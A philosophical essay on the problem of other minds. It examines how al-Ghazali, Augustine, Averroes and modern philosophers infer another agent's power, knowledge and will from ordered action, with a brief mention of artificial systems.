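# Inferring Power, Knowledge and Will from Action: Other Minds from al-Ghazali to Artificial Systems

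## What can and cannot be seen of another mind

Someone watching a person write a letter sees the hand, the pen and the lines of ink. The watcher does not see the writer's ability to write, her knowledge of the language or her purpose in writing, yet would normally credit her with all three. The problem of other minds is the philosophical question of whether and how people can know such things about one another. European philosophers usually trace it to René Descartes in the seventeenth century, but the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali (died 1111) had already held that ability, knowledge and purpose are hidden from the senses and that people discover them by reasoning from their effects. Engineers now face a version of the question with artificial systems, since they judge what a system can do and what it aims at largely from its behaviour.

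### Power, knowledge and will

Power (*qudra* in Arabic) is the attribute by which an agent can act. In *The Ninety-Nine Beautiful Names of God*, a commentary on the names that Muslim tradition gives to God, al-Ghazali describes power as that through which a thing comes to exist according to a plan fixed by will and knowledge. A powerful agent, on his account, acts if he wills and refrains if he wills. His example is the resurrection of the dead. God could bring it about now but does not, because he has not willed it for now, and al-Ghazali does not think this delay makes God less powerful.

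The letter-writer, too, can still write while she sleeps, since nobody has to teach her again in the morning, but a watcher at her bedside would see no trace of this ability. In modern terms, this is the difference between capacity, which is what an agent can do under suitable conditions, and performance, which is what observers see it do on a given occasion. A good letter is evidence of capacity, but the absence of a letter is poor evidence against it, because she may have had no paper or no wish to write.

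Knowledge is hidden in much the same way. If she writes a letter in French, it may contain no sign that she also knows Persian. Even her knowledge of French can't be seen directly, as the ink can, because a child who knew no French could trace the letter and leave the same marks.

Will is the attribute by which an agent settles on one of several things it could do. Al-Ghazali holds that it presupposes knowledge, because nobody can aim at something they have no notion of. A woman may intend for a week to write a letter before she starts it. Even when the letter is finished, its words do not settle her purpose, since she could write a warm note of thanks out of gratitude or because she plans to ask for a loan.

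An observer can be right about one of a person's attributes and wrong about another, because human knowledge and power are separate. Al-Ghazali reports that even the Mu'tazilites (an earlier school of Islamic theology) and the philosophers accepted this, although they argued that God's power and will both reduce to knowledge. In their view, God's knowledge that a thing would be good is enough for it to exist, but humans act through a body, which must be sound and strong before their knowledge can accomplish anything. A scholar who breaks her wrist, for example, knows as much French as she did before but may be unable to write it.

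Al-Ghazali observes that things are manifest or hidden only in relation to some way of perceiving them, and that the senses reach no further than a person's outer skin, however good the light or close the observer. He argues that skin is not what makes someone human. The skin and the other parts could change, and food does replace the parts of the body between childhood and adulthood, yet the person remains the same. This shows that a person is not a particular stock of matter, but not that a person is something over and above the way the matter is arranged, since an arrangement can also survive the replacement of its parts. The weaker conclusion is enough for the letter example, because even someone who thinks that knowing French is a state of the brain will agree that the watcher across the room does not see it.

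### One's own mind and another's

The writer herself does not have to watch her own hand to find out whom she is writing to. *Other Minds*, Anita Avramides's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an asymmetry in which people mostly know their own thoughts and feelings directly, without inferring them from evidence, but seem to learn about other people's through behaviour. There are exceptions, since a person sometimes does not notice that she is angry until a friend tells her.

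A. J. Ayer, an English philosopher writing in 1953, thought that neither better instruments nor a new sense could close the gap. He compared other minds with the past. A person who missed an event happened to be born too late, but it is no accident that one person is not another. Telepathy would not help either, because if the watcher came to share the writer's feelings, they would then be the watcher's own, and the question of what she feels would remain. Ayer concluded that "telepathy is no better than the telephone". He was thinking of experiences such as pain. Abilities add a further difficulty, since a writer who is thinking about her dinner is having no experience of her French for a telepath to share.

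Gilbert Ryle denied that the asymmetry is this deep. Gomes (2011), in *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?*, quotes his view that the ways people find out about themselves and about others show "differences of degree, not of kind". Ryle's view looks strongest for power. The writer may be sure that she can still form the Greek alphabet she learned at school, then try it and discover that she cannot. She learns this from her own performance, much as an onlooker would. People can also be wrong about what they know, as when someone starts to recite a poem and gets stuck at the third line. The asymmetry is greatest for will. People do misjudge their own motives, but the writer rarely needs evidence that she is trying to write to her sister. An argument from one's own case to other people is therefore better supported for purposes than for abilities.

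### The thin problem and the thick problem

The problem of other minds covers two different doubts, which Avramides calls "thin" and "thick". The thin doubt is the everyday one about what somebody thinks or feels, such as whether a writer is really grateful or whether she understood the question she is answering. The thick doubt is the radical one about whether anyone else thinks or feels at all.

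The thick problem is modelled on Descartes' doubt about the external world, which he reached in stages. He first considered that the senses sometimes deceive, then that all experience might be a dream, and finally that an evil demon might be producing the appearance of a world that does not exist. Applied to other people, the first stage raises only the thin problem, since everyone is sometimes wrong about what another person is feeling. The last stage raises the thick problem, because the demon might have surrounded a single thinking being with automata that walk and write letters but feel nothing. Solipsism is the belief that one is alone in this way.

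The thin problem can also be difficult. In 1689 John Locke asked whether a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, while taking it for granted that both men had minds.

Solving one problem may not help with the other. The watcher could prove that the writer has a mind and still not know whether she is grateful. Conversely, some theorists of knowledge, including Alvin Goldman and Fred Dretske, hold that people can know what others feel without first refuting the demon. The demon may also be a distraction. Gomes points out that such doubts arise for any subject. The world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with everyone's memories, but nobody concludes that history is peculiar. The asymmetry is peculiar to other minds, and it raises the question of how people know about one another, even for someone who has no doubt that they do.

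The main arguments divide roughly along this line. Al-Ghazali's inference from well-ordered action addresses the thin problem, because it concerns which attributes the maker of a thing must have. John Stuart Mill's 1865 argument from analogy addresses the thick one, in answer to Thomas Reid's charge that Descartes's framework ends in solipsism. Philosophers who treat other minds as the best explanation of behaviour also address the thick problem, since they have to beat rival explanations, such as God working other people like puppets, but the same method can settle whether the letter is sincere. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein mostly reject the thick problem because they think it is undermined by the prior question of how anyone could even form the thought of a pain that is not their own. Those who say that people simply perceive anger in a face can readily accept the thin problem, but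 they blame the thick one on a mistaken picture of behaviour as a veil that hides the mind.

Artificial systems raise both the thin problem, about power and will, when we test what a system can do or what it aims at, and the thick problem of whether a machine understands anything at all. Here we can no longer dismiss doubt about understanding as purely academic.

### Before al-Ghazali

The thick problem hardly appears in Greek philosophy. Plato and Aristotle discuss the value of friendship without asking why anyone should believe that there are others to be friends with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names one possible exception in the West before Descartes, Augustine (354–430), bishop of Hippo in North Africa. He also wrote the best-known earlier Latin statement that minds are invisible.

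In *On the Trinity*, Augustine asks why Christians love the apostle Paul, a man they have never met and whose soul has left his body. He answers that they love Paul's righteous mind, and so he has to explain how they know what a mind is. He says that when people see a living body move, they perceive in it something like what they have in themselves, because they move their own bodies in the same way. They do not see the mind itself. In the next book, Augustine asks how a mind could know another mind if it did not know itself.

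A modern outline of the text, Cambridge University Press's *Book 8* (2012), classes this as analogical reasoning. The label fits the appeal to likeness, but it fits the next sentences less well. There Augustine says that animals also perceive that people and other animals are alive, "immediately and most easily by some natural agreement". A creature without reason is not drawing a conclusion from premises. The passage therefore gives some support both to those who later said that people infer other minds and to those who said that no inference takes place.

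He also finds a limit to what bodily signs can teach. Even if certain movements mark a man as righteous, nobody could recognise them as signs of righteousness without already knowing what righteousness is. People who are not righteous also recognise it, so they cannot have got the idea from their own character. He concludes that they discern it within themselves, as a truth present to the mind. The difficulty remains even if we reject that conclusion, and it applies to the letter as well, because a watcher who had no notion of a purpose would not acquire one by studying the ink more closely. Augustine is asking where the knowledge comes from, and nothing in the chapter suggests that other bodies might be moving about with no minds in them.

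Indian philosophers debated the thick problem of other minds well before Descartes. Dharmakirti, a Buddhist philosopher of the seventh century, denied the reality of the external world and so could be accused of solipsism. He replied in a treatise that people cannot perceive other minds but infer them from speech and action.

### Al-Ghazali and his subject

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali*, by the historian Frank Griffel, al-Ghazali was born around 1056 in Tus, in present-day north-eastern Iran, and studied in nearby Nishapur with al-Juwayni, a leading theologian of the Ash'arite school of Sunni Islam. In 1091 he received a prestigious teaching post in Baghdad. He gave it up four years later because he had decided that serving sultans and caliphs was incompatible with a religious life. In his *Incoherence of the Philosophers*, he attacked twenty teachings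 of the Arabic followers of Aristotle, above all Avicenna (died 1037), mainly because they had not proved what they claimed to have proved. But he also adopted much of their logic and metaphysics.

Al-Ghazali was trained in kalam, the rational theology of Islam, whose practitioners defended articles of faith with arguments and answered objections to them. Much of kalam concerned the attributes of God, of which al-Ghazali lists seven: life, knowledge, power, will, hearing, sight and speech. In his theological treatise *Moderation in Belief*, power, knowledge and will are primarily attributes of God. He took the inference from ordered action to a knowing agent from kalam.

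Ash'arite theologians also taught occasionalism, the doctrine that God directly produces every event and that created things have no causal power of their own. In the standard example, al-Ghazali argued that we observe only that cotton burns when fire touches it, not that the fire causes the burning. On this view, the regular course of events is a habit that God maintains and could interrupt. Historians disagree about how strictly al-Ghazali held the doctrine, but in the *Names* he says that God creates human powers, which would include the letter-writer's power to write.

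Al-Ghazali discusses knowledge of other people while explaining two of God's names, the Manifest and the Hidden. He says that God is hidden from the senses and the imagination but manifest to reason. He then asks why people disagree about God if God is manifest, and answers that a thing can escape notice because it is everywhere. If the sun never set, people would see colours and never realise that light was something added to them. Readers may find it strange that one being should be both manifest and hidden, so he offers a case they already accept. What makes a man human is hidden from the senses but manifest to anyone who infers it from his wise and orderly actions.

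The human case suits this purpose partly because we can see people's orderly actions stop when they sleep, faint or die, whereas on al-Ghazali's view the order of the world never stops. But the comparison works only for a reader who is already certain that other people have minds. Al-Ghazali relies on that certainty without arguing for it, so anyone who wants to use his reasoning against the solipsist has to supply an argument for it.

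## How al-Ghazali infers power, knowledge and will from ordered action

In the *Names*, al-Ghazali says that anyone who looks at a written word becomes certain that it had an author who was knowledgeable, able, hearing, seeing and alive, even though "nothing points to him except the shape of a single word". He says that each atom, star, plant and animal likewise shows that someone must have arranged it, planned it and given it its particular qualities.

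Hearing and sight don't belong on the list, since deaf people write and blind people sign their names. Al-Ghazali is more careful in *Moderation in Belief*, where he bases God's hearing and sight on scripture and on the principle that a creator cannot lack a perfection his creatures have, rather than on the order of the world. The list also leaves out will. He may have it in mind when he says that someone gave each thing its particular qualities, because elsewhere he says that will selects one set of qualities from the many a thing could have had.

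Will does appear in the Book of Love, part of his largest work, the *Revival of Religious Learnings*. There he imagines us watching a man write or sew. (The Arabic includes the sewing, but Fazlul Karim's abridged English version omits it.) Al-Ghazali says the man's life, knowledge, power and will to do the work are plainer to us than his other characteristics. We do not know whether he is angry or ill, and we may be unsure of his exact height and colour. Yet we know his life, power and will only through his movements.

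Al-Ghazali probably considers an invisible will plainer than a visible complexion because he is picking out what the work requires. A tailor can sew the same sleeve in a good or bad temper, so we cannot infer his temper from the sleeve. But if he could not sew it without skill and the will to sew, the sleeve is evidence of both. We can therefore infer only the hidden features that the act required, and each step of the inference depends on a claim about what acts of that kind require.

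### The argument in premises

Suppose the letter-writer has just written "The boat leaves on Thursday". Al-Ghazali's argument, put together from these works and applied to her sentence, is as follows.

1. The line exists, and a few minutes ago it did not.
2. Whatever an agent brings into existence, the agent had the power to produce. So the writer has power.
3. The strokes of the line fit together into letters, words and a sentence.
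4. Nothing ordered in this way comes from an agent that does not know what it is making. So she has knowledge.
5. She could just as well have written the line slightly higher on the page, or a minute later.
6. Her power and knowledge extend equally to all these options, so something else in her must have settled on one of them. This is will.
7. Only a living thing can know and will. So she is alive.

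Al-Ghazali never lists these seven steps together, and he does not always distinguish them. In *Moderation in Belief* he argues for God's power with a syllogism: every well-ordered act comes from a powerful agent, the world is a well-ordered act, and therefore the world comes from a powerful agent. Here the evidence of power is the act's order, not just its occurrence. But the proof he adds for anyone who doubts the first premise relies only on the fact that something has come into existence.

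### Power

In al-Ghazali's proof, an act comes either from the agent's bare existence or from something additional to it. If it came from bare existence, it would have existed for as long as the agent had. The woman is forty years old and the line is four minutes old, so her existence alone does not account for it. Al-Ghazali calls the additional attribute "power".

But the missing factor might lie outside the agent. Perhaps she had no pen until four minutes ago. Similarly, a fire can burn all morning and char a piece of cotton only at noon, when the cotton falls in, and nobody concludes that the fire acquired an attribute then. Al-Ghazali would not accept the fire as a counterexample, because he counts as agents only those who act by choice. In the seventeenth discussion of the *Incoherence* (*Tahafut al-Falasifa*), he says that fire is inanimate and "has no action".

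That reply protects the second premise but makes it harder to apply. Power in his full sense includes the ability to refrain. The appearance of a line alone cannot show that she had this ability, so an observer who wants to prove power in this sense needs the argument for will first. The line does show capacity, in the modest sense that whoever produced it was able to produce it then.

A single success leaves even capacity in doubt. If a beginner hits the bullseye with her first dart, few people would say that she can hit bullseyes. This may be a reason to include order in the premise about power, as *Moderation in Belief* does. A well-made sleeve contains hundreds of stitches, each of which could have gone wrong, so it is unlikely to be the result of luck.

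The argument also leaves open how far an agent's power extends. The line shows that the woman can write a short sentence, but not that she can sail the boat. Al-Ghazali, however, wants to say that God has one power that produces everything. *Ghazali's Chapter on Divine Power in the Iqtiṣād* (2008), Michael Marmura's study of the relevant part of *Moderation in Belief*, explains that for al-Ghazali this single power directly causes each created thing, and that God does not have separate powers for different kinds of effect. Al-Ghazali needs a further argument to get there, which is that all possible things need power for the same reason, namely that they are possible, so a power that reaches one of them reaches them all. This plainly fails for human beings. Writing Persian and writing French are both possible, but most people who can do one cannot do the other.

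### Knowledge

Al-Ghazali defends the fourth premise mainly by appealing to good sense. In *Moderation in Belief* he says that anyone who sees a writer produce neat lines of script is a fool to doubt that the writer knows how to write.

A rough calculation shows why the doubt seems foolish. The line about the boat has 27 characters, counting spaces. With 26 letters and a space possible at each position, there are 27 to the power of 27 strings of that length, or about 4 followed by 38 zeros. Only a minute fraction of them are English sentences. Someone putting down letters at random would almost certainly produce gibberish, while someone who knows English would normally produce a sentence. Al-Ghazali does not argue from probabilities, and he claims certainty where the calculation gives only very long odds. The calculation is also evidence only against chance, and does not exclude a copyist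 who cannot read or any other process that is neither random nor knowing.

The calculation also doesn't settle what the writer knows. The line is good evidence that she knows how to form the letters. It is somewhat weaker evidence that she knows what the sentence means, because a copyist could write it without understanding it. It is no evidence that she knows whether there is a boat on Thursday, unless we have some reason to trust her.

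Observers need some prior knowledge to recognise order. Someone who had never met Arabic script might take a line of it for a decorative border, and only people who know about arms can see that a sleeve fits well. Most of us know what letters and sleeves are for, but it is harder to say what a star is for. Al-Ghazali's best cases are therefore the parts of the human body, whose uses we know, and he turns to them in both the *Names* and *Moderation in Belief*. When he says that each atom testifies to a planner, he must be relying on the thought that the atom could have been otherwise, since he can hardly mean that we see what it is for. That thought belongs to his argument for will.

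### Will and the two dates

Al-Ghazali developed his account of will in a dispute about whether the world had a beginning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher al-Farabi (died 950) followed Aristotle in teaching that it had none and that the heavenly spheres had always been moving. His successors defended this view by challenging anyone who believed in creation to explain why God made the world when he did, since all the earlier moments were empty and exactly alike, and nothing could have made one a better choice than the rest.

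In the first discussion of the *Incoherence*, al-Ghazali answers that God's will picked the moment of creation. He defines will as the attribute whose function is to distinguish one thing from another just like it. He thinks asking why will does this is like asking why knowledge encompasses what is known, since doing so is what makes each attribute what it is.

In *Moderation in Belief*, al-Ghazali explains why neither power nor knowledge can select one possible action over another. Power extends equally to two opposites. A woman who can write a line at noon can also write it a minute later, and her ability does not favour either time. To the Mu'tazilite claim that God's knowledge can perform the function of will, al-Ghazali replies that knowledge follows its object. It corresponds to things as they are and does not make them one way or another. If the woman knows that "leaves" and "departs"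 would serve equally well, this knowledge cannot determine which she writes.

The philosophers objected that nobody can choose between exact equals. In their example, a thirsty man offered two cups of water that are alike in everything that matters to him will take one only if he thinks it finer or lighter, or closer to the hand he normally uses.

Al-Ghazali replaces the cups with dates. A man badly wants two identical dates but can take only one, and he supposes that neither is more beautiful, nearer or more convenient to take. The philosophers could deny that two dates could ever be equal for the man's purposes, but al-Ghazali thinks this absurd because the case is easy to conceive. Otherwise they must say that the hungry man would gaze at the dates for ever and take neither, which everyone knows is false. Al-Ghazali concludes that the man has an attribute that can select one of two equal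 things. European writers later told the same puzzle about a donkey between two bales of hay and named it after the fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan.

Al-Ghazali adds that the philosophers' own astronomy includes a selection among equal options. They held that the outermost heaven is a uniform sphere that turns about two fixed poles. But any pair of opposite points on a uniform sphere would have served equally well as poles, and the sphere could have turned the other way. If the philosophers accept that one pair became the poles without being better suited than the others, they cannot object that no moment was better suited than the others to be the first.

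Averroes (died 1198), an Andalusian philosopher who answered the *Incoherence* point by point, argued that the man prefers eating to going hungry, not one date to its equal. When he takes the date on the left, he is choosing to have a date over having none. This seems right about what the man wants, though it does not explain why he takes the left one. On Averroes's view, that explanation can be trivial. The man's arm may have been hanging on that side, or some small event in his body may have made him reach left without his noticing. Al-Ghazali can stipulate that the dates are alike in every way that matters to the man, but it is harder for him to stipulate that nothing in the man's body favours one side.

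So the example of the two dates may be poor evidence for the attribute al-Ghazali has in mind. A die lands on one of six equal faces, yet nobody credits it with a will. The sixth premise therefore also needs the claim that neither natural causes nor chance selected the outcome. Al-Ghazali can make this claim because he believes that God decides how each die falls. Someone who does not share this belief cannot infer, from the fact that one option came about, that whatever produced it willed it.

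In the woman's case, the position of the line is the weakest evidence of will, since it may depend on where her wrist happened to rest. Her message is much better evidence, because she had a reason to send that message and not another. But this means she preferred that message, so the options were never equal. Al-Ghazali needed exactly equal options for his dispute about the first moment. An observer learns more about what a person wants when the options differ, because a man's choice between two identical dates shows only that he wanted a date.

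### Why will needs knowledge, and knowledge needs life

In the first discussion of the *Incoherence*, al-Ghazali says that will selects without a reason, and in the seventeenth he says that it is directed at something known. The two claims are consistent if will requires awareness of the options but no reason to prefer one of them. The man can choose the left date without thinking it better, but he has to know it is there.

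Al-Ghazali makes the second claim in reply to an objection about miracles. He has argued that no created thing has to follow from any other, and the philosophers ask whether anything is then impossible for God. They ask whether God could create a will with no knowledge of what it wills, create knowledge in something that is not alive, or move a dead man's hand so that it wrote a book. If he could, they say, ordered action would no longer indicate knowledge or power in the one who seems to act.

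Al-Ghazali accepts that God has no power over the impossible, which he says can take three forms. The first is to affirm and deny the same thing. The second is to affirm the particular while denying the general, as in saying that something is a horse but not an animal. The third is to affirm two things while denying one of them. Nobody can be at home and somewhere else at once, because we understand being at home to include not being elsewhere.

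Al-Ghazali thinks that a will without knowledge is impossible in this strict sense, because we understand will as "the seeking after something which is known". A woman who moves her pen with no idea what letters are is not trying to write "boat", although she may be trying to make marks. "Known" here must mean that she is aware of what she seeks, not that she is right about it, since people often seek things that do not exist.

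If will includes knowledge by definition, then proving will in the seven steps also proves some knowledge. A deliberate scribble shows a knowing agent as surely as a sonnet does, because the scribbler knew that she was making marks. Order is still worth looking for, since it indicates how much the agent knows and about what.

Al-Ghazali argues in the same way about knowledge and life. He says God cannot create knowledge in inorganic matter, because by inorganic matter we understand something that has no cognition. If a stone came to know things, we could no longer call it inorganic in that sense, and if it still cognised nothing, whatever God had put into it could not be called knowledge. The English translator's word "inorganic" may mislead a modern reader, since the Arabic *jamad* means anything inanimate, regardless of its chemistry. Al-Ghazali rules out a thing that knows while remaining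 inanimate, but he does not claim that the material of a stone is unfit for thought. In the same discussion he says that matter can change from one form to another, and that dust turns by stages into plants, blood, sperm and finally living animals.

"Life" also has a special meaning. The entry on the Living in the *Names* defines a living thing as one that acts and perceives, with self-awareness as the lowest degree of perception. Whatever lacks self-awareness is dead. On this definition an oak is not alive, and we cannot infer from a letter that its writer breathes, eats or grows. *Moderation in Belief* also says that by "living" we mean only what is aware of itself and knows itself and other things.

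The seventh premise is therefore very unlikely to be false, but it adds little. It could not help someone who was unsure whether a thing had knowledge, because he would be just as unsure whether it was alive in al-Ghazali's sense. The links from will to knowledge and from knowledge to life are conceptual. If the writer has a will, she must also have knowledge and be alive, but we need evidence to show that she has a will.

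### From the observed to the unobserved

The argument from order predates al-Ghazali. Al-Ash'ari (died 935), the founder of al-Ghazali's school, gives a short version in the *Kitab al-Luma'*, a handbook of theology in questions and answers. He says that well-ordered works come only from someone who knows. For example, a person who has not learned the craft cannot weave figured brocade. He adds that works come only from someone powerful and living. Otherwise, he argues, we could not tell whether the people whose work we see were themselves powerless and dead.

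This last argument shows that we all rely on the principle when we deal with one another and would find it very hard to give up, but it does not show that the principle holds beyond human beings. Theologians called the step they needed here inference from the present to the absent. The "present" is what people meet in ordinary experience, such as weavers and writers, and the "absent" is above all God.

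Al-Ghazali's teacher al-Juwayni saw that the step was dangerous. Every weaver we have met has a body, so a careless reasoner could conclude that God has one too. In his *Irshad*, or *Guide*, he therefore required a link between the two cases and listed four kinds:

- **Cause:** if having knowledge is what makes a person a knower, then God too is a knower because he has knowledge.
- **Condition:** if a person must be alive in order to know, then God must be alive.
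- **Definition:** if a knower simply is one who has knowledge, the definition applies to every knower.
- **Indication:** if skilled work points to knowledge in a weaver, it points to knowledge in whoever made the world.

The argument from the written word uses the fourth kind of link, and al-Ghazali uses the second to infer life. The first and third lead to a doctrine that set his school apart. Noble Sanctuary's *Knowledge of God*, an English version of a creed presented as al-Ghazali's, states that God is knowing by virtue of his knowledge and willing by virtue of his will. The philosophers and the Mu'tazilites rejected this. Al-Ghazali reports in the sixth discussion of the *Incoherence* that they agreed in calling God knowing and powerful, but took the words to refer to his single essence. They accepted that a person's knowledge is added to the person, but denied this of God because additions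 would make him plural. We can distinguish a person from her knowledge, since the woman existed for years before she learned French, but a being that had never lacked knowledge would provide no such evidence.

Al-Juwayni later lost confidence in the four links. In the *Burhan*, a work on legal theory, he objected that created knowledge and eternal knowledge differ in kind, and asked how a shared definition could join them. Al-Ghazali, too, was ready to reject reasoning from people to God when his opponents used it. The philosophers had argued that God cannot choose between equal moments because people cannot choose between equal cups. Before he gives the example of the dates, al-Ghazali replies that God's knowledge is unlike ours in many ways and that his will may be unlike ours as well. The reply is fair, but a philosopher could use it against him. If God's will may differ so much from a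 tailor's, it is hard to see why God's ordered works must come from anything like a tailor's knowledge.

Al-Ghazali's logical writings contain the sharpest criticism of the rule. In the *Mi'yar al-'Ilm* (*The Standard of Knowledge*) he considers someone who argues that the maker of the world has a body because all the tailors, builders, cobblers and carpenters he has examined have bodies. If this person has not examined the maker of the world, he has examined only some makers and cannot draw a conclusion about all of them. If he has, he does not need the evidence from the other makers. The same dilemma threatens the fourth premise of the argument from the written line. Even if every maker of ordered things that we have examined had knowledge, that would not show that every such maker has it.

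The premise therefore needs better support than a survey, and al-Ghazali thinks it has it. He holds that we can see directly, by reason, that ordered work requires knowledge, but that we see no such connection between making things and having a body. This has some plausibility. When a sleeve fits an arm, it is natural to think that the maker had both in mind, whereas the fit doesn't depend on how he held the needle. But this may seem natural only because of the makers we are used to. Bees build hexagonal cells without geometry, and al-Ghazali himself credits the design to God, not the bee. David Hume raised the general worry in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), where he argues that we are sure a house had a builder because we have seen houses built, but nobody has seen a world being made.

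Averroes raises a related doubt in his reply to al-Ghazali, *Tahafut Al-Tahafut* (*The Incoherence of the Incoherence*). He distinguishes agents that act by nature from agents that act by will, and asks whether there might be an agent that resembles neither natural things nor the willing agents of human experience. If there could be, ruling out a blind natural process as the source of ordered work is not enough to establish knowledge and will, because the work might have come from something that our words "knowledge" and "will" describe poorly.

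The doubt is much weaker when the unknown agent is another human being. The woman with the pen is like the person watching her in body, upbringing and training, and whatever makes knowledge necessary for his own letters very probably makes it necessary for hers. But the theologians count the human writer among things present to us, which conceals a difficulty in al-Ghazali's position. He insists that nobody perceives her knowledge or her will, so only the ink and the moving hand are present. A person finds the knowledge together with the ordered act only in his own case. In the *Revival* al-Ghazali says that nothing is clearer to us than our own soul, yet he does not use this to explain how we come to be so sure about the tailor.

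## Whether the ordered act belongs to the one who seems to perform it

Al-Ghazali comes closer to explaining this certainty in the *Incoherence of the Philosophers* (*Tahafut al-Falasifa*), when he answers the objection about the dead man's hand. The philosophers ask him to suppose that God sits a corpse up and moves its hand so that it writes a book. The corpse has neither life nor power and sees nothing, but its eyes are open and directed at the work, and a visitor would take it for an author.

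The philosophers think that this would undermine the inference from orderly writing to a knowing writer. They also think that nobody could tell a voluntary movement from a tremor, since a hand might move in an orderly way while its owner had no more control over it than over shivering.

Al-Ghazali dismisses a will without knowledge as a contradiction in terms, but he cannot dismiss a writing corpse in the same way, because the idea of a hand moving across paper implies nothing about what its owner knows. He therefore accepts that the writing corpse is possible in itself, and says that we reject it only because it goes against the usual course of events.

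### God as the writer

Al-Ghazali holds that the order of the book would still be evidence of knowledge, "for it is God who is the agent". God arranges the words and writes them through the dead man. The visitor is right to infer that whoever produced the book knew how to write, but wrong to think that the dead man sitting in front of him produced it.

This reply saves the premise that nothing ordered comes from an agent without knowledge, because the corpse is not the agent. But the argument about the letter-writer also relied on the unstated premise that the woman whose hand moves produces the line. The dead man's hand shows that this second premise needs its own support. The order of the writing can't provide it, since the line could look the same whoever moved the hand.

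A strict occasionalist faces the same difficulty with a living writer as with a writing corpse, which most people would consider a very strange exception. If God is the agent of the dead man's book because God produces the movement of the hand, then God is also the agent of the woman's letter. In both cases, the watcher who infers a knowing agent from order would be led to God, and would learn nothing about the woman.

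Al-Ghazali does distinguish the living writer from the dead one. *Ghazali's Chapter on Divine Power in the Iqtiṣād* explains that, in his view, God directly creates the power in every animate creature. He argues for this while defending the doctrine of acquisition (*kasb*), according to which people acquire acts that God creates. So although God moves both hands, he creates a power only in the woman. The watcher needs some way to tell which of them he is looking at.

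### Tremor and voluntary movement

Al-Ghazali's answer starts from the observer's own experience. Suppose a man whose hand is shaking from fever reaches for a cup. He notices a difference between the shaking and the reaching. Al-Ghazali says we call whatever makes this difference "power". We learn from this that a movement can happen with or without power.

When we then see someone else make many coherent movements, we come to know that she has power over them. Al-Ghazali says that God creates this knowledge in us and that it depends on events following their regular course. We know that she has this power, but we have not proved that she must have it, because God could have moved her hand without giving her any power over it.

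The experience of reaching for the cup may show less than it seems to, because al-Ghazali's point about fire and cotton also applies to the man's arm. The man is aware of trying to reach, and his arm moves, but he does not observe the trying cause the movement. "Power" here can therefore mean only whatever distinguishes voluntary movements from tremors, which leaves open what causes the movements.

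It is also unclear how much the coherence of the movements can show. Al-Ghazali reasonably asks for many movements that fit together, since a single jerk of the arm might be voluntary or involuntary. But a sleeper's chest rises and falls evenly, and nobody concludes that he is choosing to breathe. In the *Ninety-Nine Names*, al-Ghazali himself mentions bodily states that continue without our choice, and treats their order as evidence of God. The observer must therefore know which orderly movements people make at will, but the only movements he has sorted in this way by direct experience are his own.

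### Whether this is an argument from one's own case

Al-Ghazali uses the observer's own case to explain what power is, but he does not say that other people resemble the observer and that what is true of the observer is therefore probably true of them. An argument from analogy would need such a premise. On his account, we look at the other person's movements and the knowledge comes to us.

Al-Ghazali says that this happens through habit, but the comparison with fire is imperfect. A man who expects cotton to burn has seen fire and burning together many times, but he has never observed another person's power together with her movements. He therefore lacks the repeated experience that usually forms a habit.

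There are two ways to fill this gap. The observer may draw on his own experience, since he has often moved his hand with power. If he extends what he has learned to the woman, the reply contains an argument from one's own case, even if al-Ghazali doesn't spell it out, and it faces the difficulty that the observer is generalising from one person to everybody else. Alternatively, God may create the knowledge in us when we see her move. Then the observer makes no inference, and thinking about tremors only helps him understand what the word "power" means. Al-Ghazali's text seems to allow either reading, although his statement that God creates the knowledge fits the second better.

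Al-Ghazali also answers only part of the philosophers' question, which was about knowledge as well as power. He explains how we know that another person has power, but his reply about knowledge concerns God. To say that the letter-writer knows French, he presumably has to treat her knowledge like her power, as something that usually accompanies such movements.

### Knowledge of what could have been otherwise

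The philosophers think al-Ghazali has no right to appeal to the usual course of events. They say that if God can do anything that involves no contradiction, a man who left a book at home should admit that he doesn't know what is there now. The book might have become a horse and fouled the library. When the man meets a stranger, he should also hesitate to say that the stranger was ever born, since God might have turned a piece of fruit from the market into this person.

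Al-Ghazali replies that we can know that something possible will not happen. A prophet, for example, might know that a certain traveller will not come home tomorrow, although nothing prevents the traveller from coming. In the same way, God has created in us the knowledge that books do not turn into horses, and repeated experience of the usual course of events fixes that knowledge in our minds.

This seems right as far as it goes. A passenger can know that the boat left on Thursday, even though it could have stayed in the harbour. Likewise, someone who doubts other minds needs to do more than describe a way the woman's hand could move without her having power over it.

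The harder case is when God does interrupt the usual course of events. Al-Ghazali says that God then stops creating in us the knowledge that such things do not happen, and it leaves our hearts. If he means that we stop being convinced, the visitor who sees the corpse writing would be in doubt and would not be deceived. But al-Ghazali may mean only that our conviction would no longer be knowledge. Then one visitor could watch a living author and another a corpse, and both could be equally sure that they were watching a living man. Only the first would know it, and neither could tell from what he saw which visitor he was.

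### The bee and the newborn

Al-Ghazali also describes ordered actions that require no miracle, performed by creatures that do not understand why the actions work. In the *Ninety-Nine Names*, he says that God guides the newborn child to the breast as soon as it leaves the womb, the young bird to pick up seeds when it hatches, and the bee to build its cell as a hexagon. He says this shape suits the bee's body best, holds together best and is least likely to leave damaging holes.

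The bee's hexagonal cells give it the most room for its wax without wasting space, though nobody supposes that the bee has worked this out. Among regular polygons, only triangles, squares and hexagons can cover a flat surface without gaps when all the tiles are the same. To enclose one square centimetre, a triangle needs about 4.56 centimetres of wall, a square needs 4 and a hexagon needs about 3.72. A circle needs only about 3.54, but circles leave gaps between them.

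*On the Spider* (Thicket and Thorp, 2011), a translation from *The Wisdom in God's Creation*, traditionally attributed to al-Ghazali, contains a similar description. The spider waits in the corner of her net, rushes out when she senses a catch, and leaves some of her prey tied up until she next needs food. According to the passage, God has given her the means to achieve what people achieve "through discursive thought and artifice".

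These animals are in one way a bigger problem for the watcher than the dead man is. Al-Ghazali sets aside the writing corpse because such things do not happen in the usual course of events, but bees build hexagons every summer. Since the usual course includes orderly work by creatures that do not understand it as well as by those that do, the watcher cannot tell from habit alone which kind he is looking at.

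The watcher could look at more than one piece of work. The newborn finds the breast without lessons, but the woman needed years to learn to write. She can write a different line if somebody tells her that the boat has been cancelled, and she can explain what the first one meant. This is good evidence that the order of her writing depends on something in her, and much more evidence than the single written word that al-Ghazali thought would be enough. The bee may well know something too, such as where the next piece of wax should go. But it doesn't know why a hexagon is a good shape, so an observer has to say which knowledge he is inferring.

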